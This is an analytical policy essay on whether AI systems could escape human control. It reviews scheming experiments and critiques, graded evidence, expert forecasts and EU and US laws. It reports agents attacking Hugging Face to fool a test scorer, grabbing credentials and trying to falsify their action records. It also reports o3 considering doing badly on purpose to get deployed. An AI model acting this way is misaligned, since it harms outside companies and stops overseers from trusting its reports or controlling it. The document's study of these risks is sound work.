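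The theory gives researchers reason to look for resistance to shutdown. It does not give the probability that any particular trained system will resist, so experts argue over experimental evidence instead.

### Scheming and the apes

Many of these experiments test for "scheming", covertly and strategically pursuing aims that developers did not intend. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare them with attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and researchers thought they were close to talking with animals. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim. The recordings showed that trainers had unknowingly prompted him, and that he mostly produced strings of signs until food arrived.

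Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, see the same faults in research on scheming, including reliance on anecdotes. In a famous story, OpenAI's GPT-4 decides to hire a human worker online and falsely tells that person it is blind. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested the website and did the browsing.

A second fault is a lack of controls. In one study, researchers instructed a model to give wrong answers on dangerous subjects, and it gave more wrong answers, which shows mainly that models follow instructions. Another study found that OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its chess games against a strong opponent. Summerfield and colleagues accept that result but object that the study also defined cheating to include unexpected moves, which might simply be bad ones.

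Sceptics also think that frightening stories make ordinary behaviour look sinister. If researchers tell a model to finish a task at all costs and also to shut down, it will sometimes ignore the second instruction. A model given conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend might waver in the same way, and nobody would consider that a threat. These sceptics argue that playing a malicious character convincingly does not make a model malicious.

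This criticism is strong against claims about propensity, because a scenario with only one route to the goal cannot show how often a system would take that route if it had others. It gives less reason to dismiss the risk of harm, because customers also write careless instructions. If "at all costs" is enough to make an AI agent disable a safeguard, a company will eventually trigger that behavior by accident. The comparison with an actor also fails once the system has real tools, because an agent that is only playing a hacker can still break into a computer.

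Summerfield and colleagues want better experiments because they take the risk of scheming seriously. They give reasons why it is possible in principle, including flawed rewards and the many examples of human scheming in the text that models learn from.

### What 19 studies showed

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) chose and graded 19 studies, each of which tested at least one of eight properties that theorists consider important for loss of control. Some studies tested several properties, so there were 25 pairings of study and property to grade.

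Three of the authors scored each pairing for three kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure, content validity is whether it covers the whole property, and external validity is whether the result would hold in real use. Each score was "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient". A finding with any "insufficient" score was rated "speculative". Other findings were rated "highly" plausible or implausible if they had at least two "reasonable" scores, and "weakly" so if they had fewer.

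| Property | Findings for | Findings against | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency: carrying out plans independently | 3 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication: making and running copies of itself | 1 | 1 | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation: learning the wrong aim from correct rewards | 1 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking: scoring well without doing the task | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
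| Self-preservation: resisting shutdown | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness: using knowledge of itself and its circumstances | 3 | 3 | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | 6 | 1 | Weakly plausible |

Uuk and colleagues summarise the evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible". This phrase describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control. No study scored "reasonable" for external validity, mostly because researchers used artificial settings.

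Only one of the 25 findings reached a "highly" rating, and it went against the theory. A Google DeepMind study by Mary Phuong and colleagues found that models in 2025 mostly failed tests of situational awareness. Studies that found the opposite often could not rule out that a model had recognised the test questions from its training data.

The verdicts are less precise than the table suggests. Goal misgeneralisation was rated "weakly plausible" based on one study, and strategic deception got the same rating based on seven. When Uuk and colleagues scored more strictly, strategic deception stayed weakly plausible, but the five other properties with that label became speculative. When they scored more generously, strategic deception and agency became highly plausible, and the verdict on situational awareness reversed.

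All three raters agreed on 60% of the scores. They reached only 0.24 on a common measure of agreement, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. That figure is low partly because 79% of all ratings were "caution", the middle mark, and the measure discounts the agreement expected by luck when raters nearly always give the same mark. A measure designed for such cases gave 0.67. But with so many ratings in the middle, the scale does little to distinguish good studies from poor ones.

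All three raters work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments. The other authors work at Cambridge or the research organisation RAND, or are independent. The raters also favoured influential studies, and alarming results attract more attention than dull ones. Both the raters' affiliation and their choice of studies would tend to make the verdict more alarming, so the mild verdict of "weakly plausible" is more credible.

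The review mainly concerns the first three links and did not examine whether people could recover control or how bad the harm would be. Uuk and colleagues point out that realistic tests of the most dangerous properties may be impossible to run responsibly, much as nobody can safely build a mirror bacterium to see what it does. Their search for studies ended in August 2025, and the models in those studies date from mid-2025 or earlier.

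### July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack software. It had relaxed some safeguards for the test and intended each AI agent to work alone, without internet access. Instead, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files with one another, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

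METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to cheat. Many had received tasks that were impossible by mistake. They looked for ways to fool the program that scored the test, and attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how that program worked. They also tried to falsify the records of their actions.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot". The company found that agents had increasingly probed the limits of their environment during earlier training, and that the training had reinforced this behavior. The attack was an attempt to cheat on a test, but it gained the agents no marks because they had misunderstood how the test was scored.

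The incident considerably strengthens the case for the first link. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues had written that AI agents consistently failed at longer tasks and lost track of their progress. Five months later, hundreds of agents divided up work and worked together for days.

It also supports the second and third links, with some qualifications. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so Summerfield and colleagues' objection about leading instructions has less force here. In its written reasoning, one agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" before continuing. However, OpenAI had assigned the agents to hack something, and moving from a permitted target to a forbidden one is a smaller step than taking up hacking unprompted. The agents also seem to have been trying to pass a test, a much narrower goal than the lasting ambitions in the theory.

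Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access and passwords that might be useful to the group. Most of them shared one practical goal, fooling the same scorer, so it is less surprising that they sought the same things than it would be in instrumental convergence, where agents with different goals pursue the same means.

The evidence on the fourth link is mixed. OpenAI stopped the agents and isolated the main model involved, so people did regain control. But the company's security alert came on 19 July, eleven days after the agents had begun organising. Some staff had noticed similar activity in late May, and *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) also reports early signs. These agents were trying to score well on a test, so the case is a poor guide to how hard it would be to stop a system that had to keep running to achieve its aim.

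Sceptics such as Archer and Sinha read the same events differently. Archer thinks they show the limits of AI, because the agents kept following a plan and could not step back to ask whether it made sense. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, argues that talk of rogue minds misdirects public concern and distorts policy, and that such alarms have come about once a year since 2023. Both may be right about the language, but if agents attack other companies because they cannot question a bad plan, they still need controlling, and Archer's explanation gives no reason to expect more capable versions to stop by themselves.

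The incident alone does not show why the models behaved as they did. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes. If removing the episodes that had rewarded probing stopped the unauthorised attacks, the second link would have an identifiable cause, but developers would have a harder problem if the attacks continued.

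### Systems that suspect a test

The finding on situational awareness is now the most outdated. According to Bengio and colleagues, leading models regularly identified evaluation prompts as tests by February 2026. During one evaluation, OpenAI's o3 wrote in its reasoning that the task might be a test of alignment, and raised the option of doing badly on purpose so that it would be deployed.

Such remarks do not show that a model can tell a test from real use. Suppose they appeared in 90% of evaluations but also in 90% of ordinary conversations. They would then do nothing to distinguish the two, so researchers need to compare the rates. Summerfield and colleagues raise a related doubt about studies in which researchers ask a model whether a transcript came from an evaluation. A model could answer correctly without being able to detect that it is being tested itself, just as a program can sort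 indoor photographs from outdoor ones without detecting whether its own computer is indoors.

If a model behaves better whenever a prompt resembles a test, its good test results should not reassure a regulator, whether or not the model "knows" it is being tested. A new model that misbehaves less in tests than its predecessor may be safer, or may only be better at spotting tests. Alarming results are ambiguous too, since a model that takes a scenario for fiction may misbehave because the story seems to need a villain. Models' growing awareness of tests therefore supports the first link but makes laboratory evidence on the second and third harder to interpret.

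### Whether people could recover

Some of the best-known sceptics now accept much of the case for rapid progress. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They disagree with the pessimists mainly about what happens next, because they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than its abilities will. They want a broad set of defences, of which aligning models with human intentions is only one, and consider society's resilience the most neglected.

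They also dispute how general AI's progress is. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks where a computer can check the answer and its performance on open-ended work, and report that expert reviewers rejected research papers produced by leading AI agents. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor objected to treating AI as if it were a separate species.

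The slowness of institutions is a convincing reason to expect hospitals and law firms to take years to change, but it offers less protection against a system that acts without permission. The agents at OpenAI did not need Hugging Face to adopt them. However, doing damage on a national scale takes money, hardware and often people's cooperation, and each gives somebody a chance to notice and intervene. The main disagreement is over how much a system could do before someone intervened, and a break-in that lasted days cannot settle it.

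Stix and colleagues are much less optimistic. They argue that society is very unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat forever, because commercial and strategic pressure will give AI systems ever wider access and malfunctions will never stop completely. Even a small yearly chance of such a threat adds up over a century, which supports their claim. It does not follow that the threat will come soon or that people will fail to contain it.

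The last link, from loss of control to extreme harm, gets less attention than it should. A system that nobody can shut down would not necessarily do extreme harm. Some computer worms have circulated for more than a decade because nobody can remove every copy, and people have learned to live with them. To cause extinction, a system would also need an aim that conflicted with human survival and the means to act on it. Experts who think this plausible usually rely on instrumental convergence again, since a system that kept acquiring resources would eventually compete with people for them. Gallow's analysis gives this part of the theory the least support.

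### Who gains from each view

Several AI developers sell products that they say might be catastrophic, whereas tobacco companies denied that theirs were dangerous. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) accuses industry leaders of presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. Warning that a product is dangerous can also advertise how powerful it is. In its post about the July incident, OpenAI admits serious failures and also describes its models as "powerful, persistent, and collaborative".

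People normally give extra weight to an admission that damages the speaker. Developers' warnings invite regulation and lawsuits, so they deserve some of that extra weight, but less than they would if developers did not also benefit from them. Commercial interest does not always lead developers to raise alarm. Anthropic's researchers wrote or co-wrote at least four of the studies that Uuk and colleagues graded as evidence for dangerous properties, while researchers at its competitor Google DeepMind produced the strongest evidence against one of those properties.

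Critics and independent researchers have interests too. Archer works on responsible AI at Microsoft, which sells AI products. Kapoor and colleagues used their article to launch a non-profit whose research programme depends on their view of AI. Summerfield and colleagues point out that much of the work on scheming comes from a small, close-knit group whose members already expected very powerful AI soon, and who may interpret ambiguous results to fit that expectation. Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, also leads LawZero, an organisation that works on safer AI. But the report's writing group included Kapoor and Bommasani, and Narayanan was a senior adviser, so its statement that experts disagree comes from more than one camp.

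Access to evidence is a more practical problem than motive. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation, but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It also acknowledged that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions. Its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and said the agents were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says nothing important to the conclusions was removed without disclosure. To find out which part of the training had produced the behaviour, an outsider would need the training data, which only OpenAI has.

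## What expert forecasts say about AI catastrophe

Several organisations have asked experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, but most did not ask about the disputed steps that would lead to one. An expert who gives catastrophe a 1% chance may think that AI systems will almost never resist control, or that they often will but people will nearly always stop them. A regulator needs to know which of these the expert believes, because different evidence would change the expert's mind in each case.

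### Two groups that barely moved

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, brought together 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI. Eleven were concerned experts, recruited through staff at the institute's funder, Open Philanthropy, and through the effective altruism movement. The 11 sceptics were two AI experts and nine "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. Josh Rosenberg and colleagues published the results in *Risk Analysis* in 2025 as *Belief Updating in AI-Risk Debates*.

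The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for a million years. Participants spent eight weeks reading, arguing and revising their forecasts. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

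The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Little of even this small change came from the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The organisers chose participants because they disagreed with each other, so neither median shows what AI experts in general believe.

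Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

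This is less surprising given that the question is about capability. A sceptic who learned that AI systems could copy themselves might still think that they would have no reason to, or that people would catch them. A concerned expert probably expected the result already. Individuals could still learn a lot from near-term questions. For at least half the people in each group, some question was at least 5–10% as informative as being told whether the catastrophe would happen. For someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%, a question that informative could be about an event with a one-in-five chance of happening, which would lower their estimate to 6% if it happened and raise it to 30% if it didn't.

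The institute traced the rest of the gap to longer-term disagreements between the groups about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond. These correspond to four of the five links in the argument for loss of control. But the headline figures combine them, so they don't show how much of the gap each disagreement explains.

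The gap shrank when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of harms, including a halving of the population or very low well-being. The sceptics then gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%. Most of the sceptics evidently thought that serious harm from AI was possible, but that it would take longer and would probably stop short of extinction. However, the wider harms include misuse and accidents, so the agreement is not specifically about loss of control.

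The institute also found a difference in worldview. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often driven others to extinction. Each starting point puts the burden of proof on the other side, so sceptics expect a justification for predicting sudden catastrophe, while the concerned group expects one for predicting safety.

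More debate is unlikely to resolve this disagreement. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier and larger tournament in which specialists and superforecasters argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. Neither side materially changed the other's views. The sceptics' low forecasts did not always mean that they wanted less done, though. One sceptic in the 2023 project remarked that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

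### Slow and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked them how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's population within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median answers for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work.

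| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Asking for two numbers is better than asking for one, because it separates most of the dispute about capability from the rest. An expert who gives 2% and 10% thinks the risk depends heavily on how good AI gets. But the 10% still includes every way AI might kill that many people. An attack by a terrorist who used AI to design a pathogen would count, as would a war that began with an error in a military AI system. If nine of the ten percentage points came from misuse, a regulator would worry most about who can use the models, whereas if nine came from loss of control, the main concern would be how developers train and supervise them.

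The 10% figure could also leave out some losses of control. If AI systems permanently took over from human governments but killed few people, that would not count as a catastrophe under the question's definition, so the probability of losing control could be higher than 10%.

The panel's expectations about smaller disasters suggest that most members had other dangers in mind. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be either errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure or cyberattacks, followed by military systems. An AI system acting on its own could carry out a cyberattack, as OpenAI's agents did a month after the survey closed, but the survey answers don't separate such attacks from those by criminals.

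### Twenty-four risks by 2030

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* comes closer to asking about loss of control. It surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each of the first two rounds, participants saw the others' anonymous answers and reasons and could revise their own. They judged 24 risks, including AI "pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values".

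On average, the experts gave this risk about a 17% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if organisations and governments took no new measures, and a 9% chance if they took "pragmatic and cost-effective" ones. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of damage, or something comparable, such as the global collapse of democracy.

These are high figures for five years, but the question was too broad to measure how likely people are to lose control. The category covers cases from a model that exploits a flaw in its scoring to one that seeks power. One participant counted a coding agent that deleted part of a company's database. Another objected that harm occurs because human values are imprinted on a model, "not because AI has its own goals". These two could agree on every fact about the deletion and still give very different probabilities. A separate category,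 "dangerous capabilities", got 21.5%, but it includes deliberate misuse by people.

The estimates are also hard to believe together. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe and the other six more than 5%. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 1 − 0.9^18 × 0.95^6, or about 89%. The researchers rightly warn against combining the figures this way, because one disaster could count under several headings. But the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave only a 25% chance that the first AI event to kill 50 people or do $100 billion of damage would happen by 2031, even assuming that one eventually happens. The two panels' estimates are consistent only if the MIT catastrophes overlap almost completely, or if many of them are harms the other panel did not count, such as the loss of privacy.

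How the MIT team recruited its panel may explain part of the difference. Some participants nominated themselves, and all rated only the risks they said they knew about, presumably the ones that worry them. The team also reports averages, which a few very high answers can raise considerably, whereas the institute reports medians. The study is more useful for comparing risks than for its absolute probabilities.

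### Whether sceptics know the argument

One survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), did cover individual links. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and received 111 responses. Participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Three of the statements directly concern disputed links.

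| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |

The groups hardly differ on whether drives for self-preservation will emerge, but they differ much more on whether people could switch off a misbehaving system. If this held in a larger sample, much of the dispute would be about recovering control, which gets less research than scheming does. The evidence is weak because the sample included about ten safety researchers at most, and most of those came from a fellowship that Field also belonged to. A rating of 3 isn't a probability, and respondents could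 interpret "sufficiently advanced" in very different ways.

Field concludes instead that many experts doubt the danger because they don't know the arguments. About 63% of participants had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and the least concerned participants were the least familiar with such ideas. (According to the abstract, only 21% had heard of the term, which is inconsistent with the survey's table.) But people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so their concern could explain their familiarity. Researchers who find the first few arguments unconvincing may also stop reading before they learn the vocabulary.

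The 2023 debate is better evidence on this point. Its sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and learned to summarise the concerned group's case, but their views barely changed. Most of them were professional-standard forecasters, not machine-learning researchers, who might respond differently. Still, a regulator should not assume that explaining instrumental convergence to sceptics will persuade them.

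Field also cites a larger 2023 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, in which roughly 40% of respondents gave catastrophic outcomes more than a 10% chance. People still quote this figure, but it predates most of the experiments on scheming and doesn't cover what would cause these outcomes.

### Whether such numbers mean anything

Some critics would ignore all of these forecasts. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points out that forecasters usually start from how often similar events have happened, and that nothing similar enough to extinction caused by AI has happened. The extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and fatal accidents have all served as comparisons, but none is close. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, agrees that the estimates have little empirical support and recommends that analysts also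 describe uncertainty in ways that don't require a probability.

This objection is strong against a single estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100, because there are no past cases of intelligent machines destroying their makers from which to calculate a rate. It is weaker against some of the individual links in the causal chain, which do have precedents. Security teams know how long it usually takes to remove malicious software from a network, and developers can count how often a model cheats on its tasks.

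Breaking the problem into steps doesn't remove the uncertainty, however. The forum post *Dissolving AI Risk* estimates the risk from loss of control alone by generating many synthetic forecasts from the views of people interested in the subject. Its headline figure is about 1.6%, but the synthetic forecasts imply a 33.2% chance that the risk is below 1% and a 7.6% chance that it is above 35%.

The headline estimate is probably too low even on the post's own figures, because it is a geometric mean. A 7.6% chance that the risk is at least 35% contributes at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the overall probability. The 59.2% chance that the risk is between 1% and 35% contributes at least another 0.6%. The overall probability is therefore at least 3.3%, about twice the headline estimate. A regulator would learn more from the spread, which shows that the estimate depends mostly on which experts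 are right about each step.

### A question for each disputed link

A regulator could commission an expert panel to answer the missing questions. Each question below assumes that the answers to the earlier ones were yes. The dates and thresholds are suggestions, but the panel needs some, or its members will interpret the questions differently.

| Disputed link | Question for the panel |
|---|---|
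| Capability | What is the chance that, by the end of 2030, some AI system will be able to keep itself running on outsiders' computers for 30 days while a professional security team tries to remove it? |
| Unintended aims | If so, what is the chance that training has given at least one such system an aim its developer did not intend, which it pursues across unrelated tasks? |
| Acting against oversight | If so, what is the chance that within a year of ordinary use it disables monitoring, copies itself or resists shutdown, without any instruction that asks for this or implies it? |
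| Failure to regain control | If so, what is the chance that its developer and the authorities still cannot stop it after 90 days? |
| Extreme harm | If so, what is the chance that it causes more than a million deaths within five years? |

Two hypothetical experts illustrate what the answers would add. The first gives 90%, 80%, 70%, 5% and 40%, and so expects systems to acquire unintended aims but people to regain control. The second gives 90%, 5%, 70%, 80% and 40%, and so thinks such aims are unlikely but very hard to contain. Both sets multiply to 1%, so a survey that asked only about the outcome would show them agreeing. If an experiment then proved that training does produce lasting unintended aims, the first expert's estimate would rise from 1% to about 1.3%, and the second's to 20%.

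Multiplying a chain of answers tends to produce small numbers, which is a known weakness of the method. Someone who answers 50% to each of five questions out of ignorance ends up with an overall probability of 3%, and so seems confident that nothing will happen. Experts also find it hard to keep assuming that the earlier steps have happened. By the fourth question, they should be imagining a system that has already held out against a professional security team in a test and has begun to act against its developer. Recovery is less likely with such a system than with today's systems. The interviewer should therefore also ask for the overall probability directly, and discuss with the expert any large difference between that answer and the product.

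The product would cover only this one route to disaster. It rightly excludes misuse, but it also excludes passive loss of control, which would need its own chain.

Evaluators could largely settle the first question by staging the contest on an isolated network. The ablation tests that METR wants could partly settle the second, if developers allowed them. The third is harder because models increasingly detect tests, so researchers would need records of ordinary use, which developers hold. On the fourth, drills could show how quickly people can stop present systems, but would be weaker evidence about more capable ones. No experiment can answer the fifth, so the panel's answers would remain educated guesses, and the regulator should label them that way.

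Most of these forecasts would also take years to check, so the panel should predict the results of some nearer-term experiments as well. For example, it could estimate the chance that unauthorised attacks would fall by more than half if OpenAI retrained a model without the episodes that had rewarded it for probing its environment. There is some evidence that well-chosen questions help. In a small Forecasting Research Institute trial with eight superforecasters, questions drawn from structured interviews with experts were on average nine times as informative about human extinction caused by AI as popular questions from forecasting websites.

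## Applying the procedure to AI loss of control

A regulator who had an expert panel's answers would still need legal power to act on them. By December 2026 the EU and three American states had laws that covered loss of control, and the US government had a voluntary scheme for examining new models. None of these governments waited for experts to agree that AI systems could escape control. Their rules differ mainly in how easily a developer who thinks loss of control is impossible can avoid addressing it.

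### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act obliges companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are large-scale harms specific to such models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted, describes one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Signatories must always assess four risks, including loss of control, which the Code defines as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

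A signatory whose engineers think loss of control is impossible still cannot leave it off the list of risks. The company has to write scenarios in which it happens, test the model, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. It must also tell the Commission's AI Office why it reached that judgement and which foreseeable changes would undermine it.

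In effect, loss of control is a default assumption under the Code, which a developer can rebut for a particular model with evidence. The assumption is mild because the developer sets its own standard of acceptable risk and may express its estimate in a word such as "moderate". The Code also invokes the precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess, but only as a reason to consider where current AI trends are heading.

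The Code largely avoids relying on the most disputed links in the causal chain. Signatories must sort models into risk tiers by capability, and may also consider propensity. Experts agree far more about what AI systems can do than about what they tend to do, so officials can apply these tiers before the dispute over scheming is resolved. The drawback is that a capable model with no tendency to resist oversight may face the same safeguards as one that resists whenever it can.

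The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. It can examine a model, require safeguards, fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and have a model withdrawn from the market, among other powers listed in the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Officials prefer to start with "technical compliance dialogues". After AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of tests in the summer of 2026, the Commission sent both companies requests for information. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing their replies on 6 December, and that formal investigations seemed likely to open that month or in January.

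However, the Act exempts research, and lawyers dispute whether it covers a company's internal tests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). A research exemption makes sense for most products, which can't hurt the public until someone sells them, but an AI system could escape control before its developer releases it.

California's SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025), which took effect in January 2026, does cover internal use. Its main duties apply to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10^26 calculations. They must publish a plan for managing "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The law lists a model "evading the control of its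 frontier developer or user" as one way such an incident could happen. These companies must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

California's legislature declared only that "there is concern" about such risks, so the state does not presume that the mechanism is real. It does require companies to disclose how they assess and manage the possibility. A company that sincerely believed loss of control was not "foreseeable and material" could probably say very little about it.

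The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Loss of control counts as such an incident if it kills or injures someone. If nobody is hurt, it counts only if a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

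The break-in at Hugging Face shows why this wording matters. There were no reports of injuries. The agents tried to falsify records, but only during a test. Because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception, the exception for tests might not apply, and lawyers could then argue about whether the risk of catastrophe had materially increased. OpenAI itself called the event a warning shot, and a reporting law should make clear whether such an event must be reported.

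New York's law has the same definitions. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, and they can be liable for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final version omits the independent audits from earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

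Illinois restored the audits in SB 315, which also takes effect in January 2027 and closely follows the other two states' definitions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an audit of compliance, so an auditor could confirm that a company had followed its safety plan exactly without finding out whether the plan would stop a model that resisted.

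The US federal government has no comparable statute. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. In November 2026 The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials look for signs of loss of control.

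A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would go further than any of these laws by making the government answer the disputed question itself instead of leaving it to developers. As Stix and colleagues describe it, the bill would require the Department of Energy to evaluate how likely loss-of-control scenarios are.

| Law or code | How it treats loss of control | Who judges the evidence |
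|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Presumes it is possible; signatories must assess it | The developer, though the Commission can demand more safeguards |
| California's SB 53 | Does not presume it; developers must disclose how they assess and manage it | The developer |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same as California | The developer, under any rules the new state office writes |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Same as California | The developer, with an auditor checking compliance from 2028 |
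| US federal framework | Avoids the question, at least in public | Federal officials, by criteria they have not published |

### How much evidence to demand

Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025) that scientific understanding and systematic analysis should guide AI policy, rather than hype. They also wanted policy to help produce evidence faster, for example by encouraging companies to test models before release and protecting outside researchers who examine them in good faith.

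Earlier that year, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell had warned in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a high standard of evidence can block the rules that would produce the evidence. This happens when officials can't require testing and disclosure until someone has demonstrated a danger, but only testing and disclosure could demonstrate it. The paper also argues that the available evidence is skewed, because companies choose what to reveal and researchers study familiar or easily measured harms more than unprecedented ones. It notes that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for better evidence to delay regulation.

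The tobacco comparison is weaker than the rest of their argument. Cigarette makers were denying strong evidence, whereas Uuk and colleagues describe the evidence for loss of control as only "weakly plausible". The history of tobacco is a good reason to be suspicious when a company asks for more research, but it doesn't show that the existing research on a different hazard is good enough.

The two groups agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Both want laws that generate evidence, and Bommasani and Casper were both in the writing group of the *International AI Safety Report*. In that report, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

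Uuk and colleagues would go further and relax the standard of evidence itself. They observe that evidence for loss of control may always look less mature than evidence for hazards with simpler causes, even if the danger is just as great, and they advise regulators not to apply one standard to both. This is reasonable for measures that gather evidence, but it would be a mistake as a general rule. A harm that depends on more uncertain steps is usually less likely to occur, and officials who demanded less evidence for complicated explanations would encourage people to invent them. Uuk and colleagues themselves warn against diverting resources from risks with stronger evidence.

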